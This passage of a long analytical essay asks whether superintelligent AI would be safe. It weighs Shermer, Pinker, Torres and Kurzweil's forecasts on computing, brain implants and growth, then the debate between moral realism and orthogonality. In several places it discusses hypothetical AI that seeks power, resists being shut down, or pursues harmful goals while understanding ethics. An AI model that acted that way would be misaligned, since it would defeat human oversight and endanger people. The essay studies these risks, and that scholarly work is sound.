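He first argues that a catastrophe would require a long chain of events. He quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who lists five: people build AI equal to a human, the AI comes to fully understand how it works, it improves itself to superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to shut it down. Winfield concludes that the risk is improbable, but this depends on how likely each event is once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 3 percent if each has a 50 percent chance, and about 59 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. An AI might also cause harm without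 completing this chain, for example without fully understanding itself.

Shermer's second reason is that AI has developed more slowly than people predicted, which leaves time to add safeguards at each stage. This argument was more persuasive in 2017 than it is now.

Shermer borrows his third reason from Pinker, who argues that stories of machines taking over the world project the psychology of aggressive men onto AI. Pinker thinks AI could just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. Finally, Shermer argues that a computer can "want" something only if it has emotions. He quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who says that an AI with wants would also face rewards and punishments, including punishments from people when it behaved badly.

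Shermer developed his case in a longer article for *Skeptic*, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*. The philosopher Émile Torres replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) argues that Shermer has misunderstood the fear, because AI safety researchers don't expect an evil or domineering machine. People who build a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they want houses there and are much more powerful than the ants. A superintelligence could destroy people in the same way. Torres adds that it wouldn't need feelings to do so, just as a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open could wreck a city without having any.

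The bulldozer shows that a machine can do harm without emotions, but it doesn't pursue a goal or adjust when something blocks its way. Torres's other example, a heat-seeking missile, is better because it adjusts its course to follow its target and presumably feels nothing. The missile has a goal in the only sense that matters for Bostrom's argument, because its behaviour reliably steers it towards the target. Chorost's point about punishment has a similar problem, since punishment deters an AI only if it interferes with something the AI is trying to achieve, and only while people can still carry it out.

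Pinker's argument supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In the passage that Shermer quotes in Skeptic, Pinker writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". If so, intelligence alone doesn't make an AI want to conquer the world or to spare people. Pinker is right that an AI need not want power for its own sake, but instrumental convergence explains why it might still seek power as a means to an unrelated goal.

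Torres claims that even a slight mismatch between an AI's values and ours could lead to extinction, which goes further than the orthogonality thesis allows. The comparison is with a phone number, where dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90 percent like the person you wanted. Some mistakes about values could be like that. An AI that cared about everything people care about except their freedom might keep them comfortable but confined. But one that valued music slightly too little would probably still leave people with good lives, only with less music. The phone number comparison doesn't show which sort of mistake designers are more likely to make. The comparison with ants is also imperfect, because people have destroyed countless colonies without coming close to wiping out ants.

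Torres also objects to the way Shermer divides people into utopians, such as Kurzweil, and dystopians, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Kurzweil has written about the danger of extinction, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky have described how much good a superintelligence with the right values could do. In his later article for Skeptic, Shermer prefers "protopia", in which AI makes life a little better each year. Gradual progress would give people more chances to correct an AI's goals, but only if they could tell the goals were wrong while the AI was still behaving well.

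## Whether human minds will be enhanced as Kurzweil predicts

Kurzweil's inheritance claim matters only if people enhance their minds before machines far surpass them. Computing is still getting cheaper, though more slowly than he expected, and AI has come close to his timetable. Brain-computer interfaces, which he relies on to keep future minds human, have made much less progress.

### Kurzweil's record

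*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text on AI, repeats Bill Gates's remark that nobody was better than Kurzweil at predicting the future of AI. It also reports that Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, but that some independent estimates have been much lower.

He reached that figure by grading 147 predictions for 2009 that he had published a decade earlier in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total, and the entirely correct predictions alone make up 78 percent.

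Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the long defence of the orthogonality thesis, twice had volunteers grade the same book's predictions. In 2013 they graded the predictions for 2009, which Armstrong had split into single statements. They could mark each statement true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say that they couldn't decide, and they rated about half true or weakly true. In 2020 a larger group graded the predictions for 2019 and marked more than half false.

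The scores differ partly because Kurzweil graded his own predictions, and partly because many of them are vague about how widely people would use a technology. For instance, he wrote that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. Software that could do this existed by 2009, but few people relied on it. A grader who asks whether the technology existed will give Kurzweil a higher score than one who asks whether most people used it.

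Kurzweil's forecasts for twenty years ahead did worse than those for ten, which is a bad sign for his 2005 forecast about 2045. But averages don't show which predictions came true. Many AI researchers thought his date of 2029 for human-level AI was far too early, and it now looks reasonable. This is only weak evidence for his predictions about nanobots, because AI advanced by a different route from the one he described.

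### Is computing getting cheaper fast enough?

In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, Kurzweil said that the price-performance of information technology doubles every year. Graphics chips, which do much of the computing for AI, have improved more slowly. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 of these chips released between 2006 and 2021. They found that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. Over two decades the difference is enormous:

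| Doubling time | Whose figure | Gain over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Kurzweil in the 2000s | about 1,000,000 times |
| 16 months | Kurzweil in 2024 | about 33,000 times |
| 2.5 years | Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 256 times |

Kurzweil gets a faster rate partly because he picks the best machine of each period, while Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fit a trend to all the chips.

Another test is how much computing people can buy. On Kurzweil's 2001 curve, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for one brain, by about 2023. His 2005 book expected this around 2020, according to a review at Fourmilab. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a powerful consumer chip, went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000 and does about 105 trillion standard calculations a second. That is 52 trillion for $1,000, which is short by a factor of about 380, or a little over 200 after allowing for inflation since 2001.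 At one doubling every two and a half years, closing the inflation-adjusted gap would take about 19 years.

The gap is smaller if less precise calculations are enough, as they are for many AI tasks. The same chip can do about 16 times as many calculations when it uses very short numbers. Matching the brain may also take less computing power than Kurzweil thought. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ operations a second, and $1,000 already buys about half that. So Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic about price, but the shortfall need not delay AI much, especially since companies can buy more chips.

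Critics have often predicted that the trend would soon end. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He wrote then that transistors would have to be smaller than atoms within about 15 years if the trend held, and that the industry planned for only perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. Kurzweil was right to expect more, since the gain he reports for 2005 to 2024 is over a hundred times as large.

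Computer hardware still faces physical limits. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. These circuits are hard to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He also warns about extrapolating from growth curves. A 1960 model fitted world population growth and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

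### When discoveries get harder

Thorstad mainly argues against the intelligence explosion, but several of his arguments also apply to Kurzweil's curves. He argues that research gets harder once the easy discoveries have been made, just as fishing gets slower in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

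Chips follow the same pattern. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues divided the growth in transistor counts by the research effort behind it. They found that each unit of effort produced one-eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971, halving about every ten years. Moore's law held for so long because companies kept hiring more researchers and spending more money.

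Bloom's figures contradict Kurzweil's assumption that computing always adds knowledge at the same rate, but Kurzweil could reply that researchers will improve too. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes a passage in which he imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times as intelligent as today's and thinking 1,000 times as fast, so a year would be like a millennium to them.

Bloom's figures are compatible with an intelligence explosion even if ideas get harder to find. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew only 18-fold. If computers did the research themselves, progress would keep its pace as long as three million times as much computing made them 18 times better at research. It would speed up if they improved by more than that.

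But research takes more than thought. Thorstad points out that if engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. The slow part may be building factories for chips, or monitoring patients with brain implants for harm, which could take years even with smarter surgeons.

### What the economy shows

If Kurzweil is right about the pace of progress, economic growth should eventually reflect it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) asked under what conditions cheaper computing would make the whole economy grow ever faster. The answer depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, mainly labour. Suppose a hospital's computers become a thousand times cheaper but it needs as many nurses as before. Wages then take up almost the whole budget, and further price cuts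 on computers save the hospital almost nothing. If computers can also do the nurses' work, the hospital can shift more and more of its spending to computers as they get cheaper.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily capital can replace labour. When σ is above 1, the owners of computers and other capital receive a growing share of income as capital improves. The economist Robin Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations in *Failed Singularity Model*. The amount of labour stays constant, innovation makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and σ is 1.25. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

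Capital's share of income rises slowly. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, which is 0.2 here. If effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year, the ratio grows by about 1.9 percent a year and takes 36 years to double. Growth would be faster if people also invested in more capital. If σ were 0.8, the same progress would shrink capital's share and there would be no takeoff.

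Nordhaus then looked for signs of a takeoff in economic data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on the published version of his paper, explains that productivity growth should be speeding up, though it was slowing, and that capital's share of income should be heading towards 100 percent. Hanson counted six predictions in the paper's 2015 version and found the best estimates contradicted four of them. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near.

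Growth has not accelerated since. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Kurzweil's economic forecasts with American growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. In his 2024 book Kurzweil acknowledges a "productivity puzzle". He has long argued that GDP misses much of the value of computers, since free products such as phone maps add almost nothing to it. That is true, but the missing value would have to be very large to explain the slow growth. The economist Chad Syverson estimated in 2017 that the productivity slowdown was costing the United States nearly $3 trillion a year, far more than most estimates of what free digital services are worth.

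These tests are better evidence about the recent past than about the next twenty years. Nordhaus had to use data from decades when computers couldn't do most jobs to estimate how well they replace people. If AI can do most jobs, this elasticity of substitution will change, and the change would be hard to predict from the old data.

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) says that for decades purchases of computing have risen almost exactly in step with falling prices, so information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. A small change in how strongly purchases respond to price could greatly change spending over time. If each halving of the price multiplied purchases by 2.3 instead of 2, spending on computing would be about four times as high after ten halvings. If each halving multiplied purchases by only 1.74, spending would fall to about a quarter.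 Quiggin thinks AI would take over the economy if there were superintelligent agents, but he finds it slightly more likely that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave many others unchanged.

A more direct problem for enhancement, which he raises in his 2005 review, is that progress had been fast in computing but slow in much else. He could download a library in minutes, but Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. He thought recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. Biotechnology has done better since, with mRNA vaccines and a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, but enhancing a brain depends on surgery and drug testing, which still don't improve as fast as chips.

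### Does more computing make a mind more intelligent?

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that fast hardware would not be enough, because human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. *Existential risk from AI*, a web page that maps such arguments, gives extracts from their article. Allen and Greaves used the term "complexity brake" for the way scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they learn more about a natural system. They expected understanding of the brain to come in irregular bursts, separated by long stretches of slow laboratory work.

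Kurzweil replied, as he had before, that the brain's initial design is simple enough to copy. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he explained that the genome sets up processes that begin with a great deal of randomness and organise themselves as the person gains experience, rather than specifying each connection in the brain. He concluded that engineers could copy these processes and let a machine learn the rest. He also argued that software improves quickly, citing a type of planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

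Events have favoured Kurzweil on AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Developers have made most of their progress through something like the third, by training large networks without knowing how the brain works. But the complexity brake still threatens the merger, because engineers can hardly extend somebody's neocortex without knowing what its signals mean.

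Even if more computing reliably brings more intelligence, it is unclear what a millionfold gain in intelligence would be. In a set of questions and answers about his 2005 book, Kurzweil instead says that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He bases this figure on estimates in the book. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which would buy 10³⁵ calculations a second. That is a billion times his estimate of 10²⁶ for ten billion human brains combined. Kurzweil is therefore comparing amounts of calculation and treating the result as a comparison of intelligence.

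Thorstad shows how strange this is by applying it to the past. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

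Thorstad's evidence is less decisive than it looks, because the result depends on the scale used. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating improves linearly, but its odds against its original version grow tenfold each time. Nobody has found a natural unit of intelligence that would settle which description is right. A more useful question is what the extra computing lets a mind do.

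More computing power lets a mind consider more options and predict their results further ahead. A navigation app with a million times the computing power could plan around tomorrow's traffic jams, but someone would still have to choose the destination. A general reasoner can also use the extra computing power to consider what is worth doing. Kurzweil's arithmetic doesn't show whether it would reach better answers or act on them. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that greater general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, but adds that the agent would also need suitable moral motivation.

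### Brain implants and nanorobots

Most people with brain implants that connect to a computer are paralysed. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls movement, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses 1,024 electrodes on threads thinner than a hair. By September 2025 it had implanted the device in 12 people. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, moved a cursor by thought at up to about 8 bits per second, which is enough to play chess or browse the web. Synchron inserts a device with 16 electrodes through a blood vessel, which avoids open brain surgery but gives patients less control.

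Implants that decode speech are more impressive. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. When he tried to speak, 256 implanted electrodes recorded his brain activity and a computer voiced the words, getting about 97 percent of them right. It produced about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation.

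These devices restore lost abilities, and so far none makes a healthy person think better. They mostly carry signals out of the brain, whereas Kurzweil's cloud-linked neocortex would also need to receive the results of thinking done elsewhere and use them as if they were its own. Other implants can send signals into the brain. In 2018 doctors used electrodes to stimulate the memory regions of epilepsy patients in patterns based on the patients' own brain activity, and scores on a memory test rose by about a third. But the stimulation helped the patients' own memory work, which is much simpler than adding a new thought.

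The number of connections has also grown slowly. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,000 electrodes to one for every thousand of the human cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons would take about 14 doublings, or a little over a century. Reaching one for every neuron would take about 175 years, while Kurzweil's prediction requires a useful link within about ten years.

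He would answer that a new method will take over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. That could happen. Scientists have already used light to record about a million neurons at once in mice, though they had to replace part of the skull with glass and alter the neurons' genes. For people, Kurzweil's proposed method is the nanobot. In 2025 a team led by Deblina Sarkar at MIT came closer to it than anyone had before. They attached cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices into an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers used light from outside to make the devices stimulate nearby neurons.

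Kurzweil was right that tiny machines might reach the brain through the blood. But the devices in this experiment went only to a spot the researchers had inflamed, and they did not read neurons' signals or communicate with a computer. Nobody has put working nanobots of Kurzweil's kind into a human brain. To meet his schedule, researchers would have to go from this experiment to billions of safe, two-way devices in healthy people by the mid-2030s.

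A faster connection might also do less than he expects. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If the limit exists because the brain handles one thing at a time, a faster connection will not remove it. The cloud could do the thinking and send back a conclusion, but the person would be following advice from a machine, much as people already do.

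### Drugs and education

People already have some ways to improve their thinking, but the measured effects are small. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved scores on mental tests by about 0.2 of a standard deviation, which would be about three points on an IQ scale. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved scores by about 0.1 of a standard deviation, or about two IQ points. The researchers found no overall benefit from dexamphetamine.

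Trying harder may not improve people's decisions either. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On stimulants, they spent more time and made more moves, but their choices were worse.

School does more than any of these pills. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by one to five points. This gain is real and reaches millions of people, but extra schooling cannot make anyone a million times more intelligent.

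### Which comes first

AI has improved much faster. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) quotes the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who recalls that AI models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Patel says that in 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied internal data from the AI company Anthropic in 2026 and confirmed that progress had accelerated in late 2025 for reasons other than faster growth in computing. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Smith points out that outsiders can't check much of this, because METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability.

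The technologist Ramez Naam, however, argues from OpenAI's data that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as Bloom found for chips.

Forecasts differ widely, and some have changed greatly in a short time. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave central estimates of May 2031 for AI that can develop software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, explains that the group had pushed its dates back to allow for limits on electricity, chips and data centres. According to jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by November 2026 the group expected an intelligence explosion to start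 in 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that AI able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027 at slightly below even. Quiggin compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away.

Even Quiggin's twenty years would be short compared with the century or more that the trend in neural recording implies. People who argue about whether machines will pass us in 2027 or 2047 are not having a similar argument about when humans will be enhanced. When several technology executives claimed in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Kurzweil had defined it as a merger through brain-computer interfaces, which has not happened.

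People already think with the help of phones and chatbots, so Kurzweil could say that the merger has begun, which is true in a loose sense. But a chatbot has its own training and, to some extent, its own aims, and it does not acquire its user's kindness by being used.

A stronger reply is that superintelligent AI could do the neuroscience itself and deliver the brain links within a few years. The century-long estimate assumes human researchers, so it would no longer apply, though testing the links' safety in patients would still take time. This may be the most likely way for Kurzweil's forecast to come true. But his inheritance claim requires the merger to come before superintelligence, and here it would come after. People would be letting a superintelligence redesign their brains, so they would have to know beforehand that it cared about them. The merger could preserve good values that the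 AI already had, but it could not be the source of them.

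## Whether moral insight can change what an agent wants

If superintelligent AI arrives before people can merge with it, their safety depends on what it wants. Rationalists hope that a mind that reasons well enough would discover what is right and then want to do it. Most of their opponents accept that such a mind could learn a lot about ethics, but doubt that this knowledge would change its goals.

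### Four premises

For reason alone to make a superintelligence safe, four things have to be true:

1. There are moral truths that hold for every reasoner.
2. A good enough reasoner can find them.
3. Finding them moves any rational agent strongly enough to override its other goals.
4. They forbid harming us.

There may be no moral truths for an AI to discover. If there are, reasoning might never reach them, just as science may never learn the eye colour of a particular dinosaur. The AI might also discover them and not care, or care deeply and conclude that the best possible future has no people in it.

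An argument that needs all its premises can't be more secure than the weakest of them, and it is usually much less secure. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to there being moral truths, and 0.7 to each later premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure these probabilities, but other figures show the same effect:

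| Probability of each premise, given the ones before it | Probability that all four are true |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |

A rationalist could answer that the premises support one another. Someone who thinks that moral truths resemble mathematical ones will expect reason to find them, so the later probabilities may rightly be high. Even if the argument fails, an AI could still treat people well because its makers trained it to. The table covers only the protection that reason would give without such training.

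The arguments of Gewirth, Sidgwick and Parfit mostly support the claims that there are moral truths and that reason can find them. They give less support to the claim that a mind with quite different goals would act on the moral truths it found.

### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest in the series, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers about 100 philosophical questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each view:

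| Question | Answers | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | Moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% | 1,719 |
| Do moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false? | Cognitivism 69%, non-cognitivism 21% | 1,636 |
| Does a moral judgement always bring some motivation? | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% | 1,429 |
| Which account of practical reason is right? | Aristotelian 39%, Humean 31%, Kantian 19% | 888 |

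Many respondents to the survey accept moral realism, which is some evidence against the assumption that educated people have stopped believing in moral truth. The survey is weaker evidence about whether reason can find moral truths, because cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements can be true, may still think that many moral truths will never be discovered.

On motivation, philosophers are almost evenly split. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, another 12 percent were undecided and 6 percent thought the question too unclear to answer. Internalism has also lost some ground. In a comparison of the 2009 and 2020 surveys, its share fell from 35 to 30 percent while externalism rose from 30 to 33 percent. (These shares are lower than those in the table because they count people who skipped the question or didn't know the subject well enough.)

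Rationalists need a stronger claim than internalism, which holds only that a moral judgement brings some motivation, so the 41 percent support for internalism overstates the support for that claim. The Kantian account of practical reason comes closer, since Kantians think that reason itself can require an agent to pursue certain ends, but it has the fewest supporters of the three accounts. Aristotelians also think that reason can judge ends, but many of them tie good ends to what makes life go well for the kind of creature one is, so a machine's good ends might differ from ours.

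If specialists in moral motivation disagree this much, the claim that moral knowledge would control a superintelligence is too uncertain to rely on heavily, even though a vote can't settle a philosophical question.

### A morality explosion

Chalmers contrasts Hume with Kant to show what is at stake. If Hume was right, a system can have any level of intelligence and rationality and still value anything. Kant's view implies that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If that is correct, an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion". Each generation of machines would drop the previous generation's irrational values, and the last would be as far above us in goodness as in intelligence.

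This would be good news, but it would also make it harder for people to decide what later machines value. Designers who had carefully given an AI their own values might see its successors reject those values as irrational.

Chalmers sees several ways the Kantian hope could fail even if Kant was partly right. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that includes morality, and a machine could be highly intelligent without it. Or intelligence might affect values without improving them. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he can't be certain.

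He also points out that people who discuss AI tend to assume a Humean design, with goals in one part of the system and reasoning in another. A chess program works like this, with a rule for scoring positions and a search for moves that lead to high scores. It isn't obvious that human minds work this way, or that every AI will. Language models, which came later, have no separate part where a programmer writes the goal, so the Humean picture describes their design less well. But that doesn't show that better reasoning would improve their goals.

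Rationalists need three things to be true, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An objectively true morality must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. He observes that such a universe would be benign, because its laws would guarantee that matter arranged intelligently enough strives towards the good.

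Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but he thinks a sensible person should give it some probability, which lowers the danger from AI without removing it. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20 percent if moral insight gave no protection, and there is a 24 percent chance that it gives complete protection. The danger then falls to 0.76 × 20 percent, or about 15 percent. That is a real improvement, but designers would still need to worry about an AI's goals.

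The truth might also lie somewhere between Hume and Kant. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström imagines an AI's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The goal could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and would always end at the same point if the Tall Order is right. But there could also be a few dozen resting points, with the starting goal determining which one the AI reached. Reasoning would then have some effect on what the AI wanted, and designers would have to give it a starting goal that reflection would turn into a good one.

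### Knowing what is right and not caring

A man finds a wallet with the owner's address inside. He agrees that he ought to return it and can explain why better than most people, but he feels no inclination to return it. He keeps the money and has no regrets. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), argued that we can imagine an amoralist without contradiction, so someone can judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it.

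An amoralist superintelligence would be very good at moral philosophy but unmoved by its conclusions. It could settle disputes that have lasted for centuries and write the best book on kindness ever published, yet still pursue a goal such as turning the Earth into paperclips.

Internalists have two main replies. One is that the amoralist doesn't really make moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that the amoralist uses "ought" as if in quotation marks, to report what other people think he ought to do. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), compares him to a woman blind from birth who has a device that turns the colours of objects into sensations on her skin. She always applies the word "red" to the right things, but we may still doubt that she fully understands it. Similarly, the amoralist may sort acts into right and wrong without fully understanding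 what those words mean.

The other reply accepts that the amoralist makes moral judgements but denies that he is fully rational. Smith holds that someone who judges an act to be right will be motivated to do it unless their practical reasoning has gone wrong. People in deep depression, for instance, sometimes know what they ought to do but can't bring themselves to care.

Smith supports this by observing that a good person's motivation changes when her moral judgement does. Suppose a friend has decided to vote for one party on moral grounds, and you persuade her that the other party deserves her vote. If she is a decent person, she will now want to vote for it. Internalists can explain this easily, but an externalist has to say that she already wanted to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be. Smith finds this explanation odd because he thinks a good person cares directly about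 things like her friends and her country's poor.

However, a machine could sensibly be designed to work as the odd account describes. The ideal AI that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001 wants something very similar, but its designers would first have to give it that desire.

Both replies may successfully defend internalism, but neither gives much reason to think people would be safe from the amoralist AI. If the AI doesn't truly judge that killing is wrong, it can still know what killing does to people and predict what any moral philosopher would say about it. If it is irrational in Smith's sense, that irrationality may not impair its engineering or planning.

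Dung likewise argues that anyone who infers a moral superintelligence from realism and internalism misunderstands what internalism implies. Suppose that anyone who judges cruelty to be wrong has some desire to avoid it. If an AI makes this judgement, we can infer that it has the desire, but if it lacks the desire, we can infer only that it doesn't make the judgement. We therefore can't infer from internalism alone that an AI will have either.

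An AI that didn't know this one important truth could still be far more powerful than we are, even if a rationalist is right that a true superintelligence would, by definition, know it.

Dung adds that the usual reasons for keeping a goal apply even to an AI that knows which goals are morally acceptable and can reconsider its own. He also thinks, more tentatively, that a superintelligence built with something like today's machine learning could have bad goals, especially if its makers used reinforcement learning. This method trains a system to do whatever earns reward, and developers can reward harmful behaviour as easily as helpful behaviour.

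Even if internalists are right and the AI does make the moral judgement, its moral motive still has to be strong enough to outweigh its other goals. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might give up 10,000 of them, but no more, to avoid killing a person. It wouldn't kill someone to make 9,000 more paperclips, but it would to make 11,000 more. It has a moral motive in both cases, so its behavior is consistent with internalism. An AI like this might behave well only while it had little to gain by harming people.

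### A perfectly consistent Caligula

Smith thinks that fully rational people who knew all the facts would come to want the same things. This view is close to the convergence claim. The philosopher Sharon Street has challenged it with Allan Gibbard's imaginary "ideally coherent Caligula", named after a Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, his desires fit together perfectly, and he never regrets anything. He can imagine his victims' pain in detail, and enjoys doing so.

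He is a harder case than the man with the wallet, because he may not be ignoring any moral judgement of his own. He can agree that other people call his conduct wrong and that it breaks every rule they live by, but he doesn't accept that either fact gives him a reason to stop.

Street argues in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Caligula is making no mistake. On her view, an agent's reasons ultimately depend on what that agent values, so Caligula has reason to torture people and we have excellent reason to stop him. She thinks Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is making no mistake either. Such characters seem irrational partly because we picture them as people like ourselves, who would surely have second thoughts. If we imagine a thoroughly alien creature with the same values, it seems more horrible than confused.

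Kantians try to show that Caligula contradicts himself. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who values anything must value their own power to choose what to pursue, and must therefore value that power in everyone. But this argument has the same gap as Gewirth's. Caligula can value his power to choose because it is his, without valuing anyone else's.

Parfit thought that agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it, whatever they want, so a man who sees the agony and feels no such reason is failing to respond to something real, even if his views contain no contradiction. This argument, which many people will find convincing, again relies on the broader sense of "reason". Caligula could fail to respond to the right reasons and still have every other part of rationality, and those other parts are what make a superintelligence powerful.

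Street's Caligula is hypothetical, so the example isn't evidence of how often minds like his would arise. Most cruel people in history told themselves falsehoods about their victims, and better reasoning might have made some of them less cruel. Psychopaths may be the closest real examples of amoralists, but psychologists have to study what they understand and how they behave before anyone can use them as evidence.

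### Can a general intelligence ignore the question of its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that intelligence in the narrow sense can serve any goal, but deny that this makes superintelligence dangerous. The usual argument has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it, while the second, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

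They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people with general intelligence reflect on their goals. A woman brought up to count grains of sand could one day ask whether it was worth doing and decide to stop.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger looks doubtful. Computers play Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about such things couldn't also ask whether anything matters more than winning at Go. They think any line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't would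 be arbitrary.

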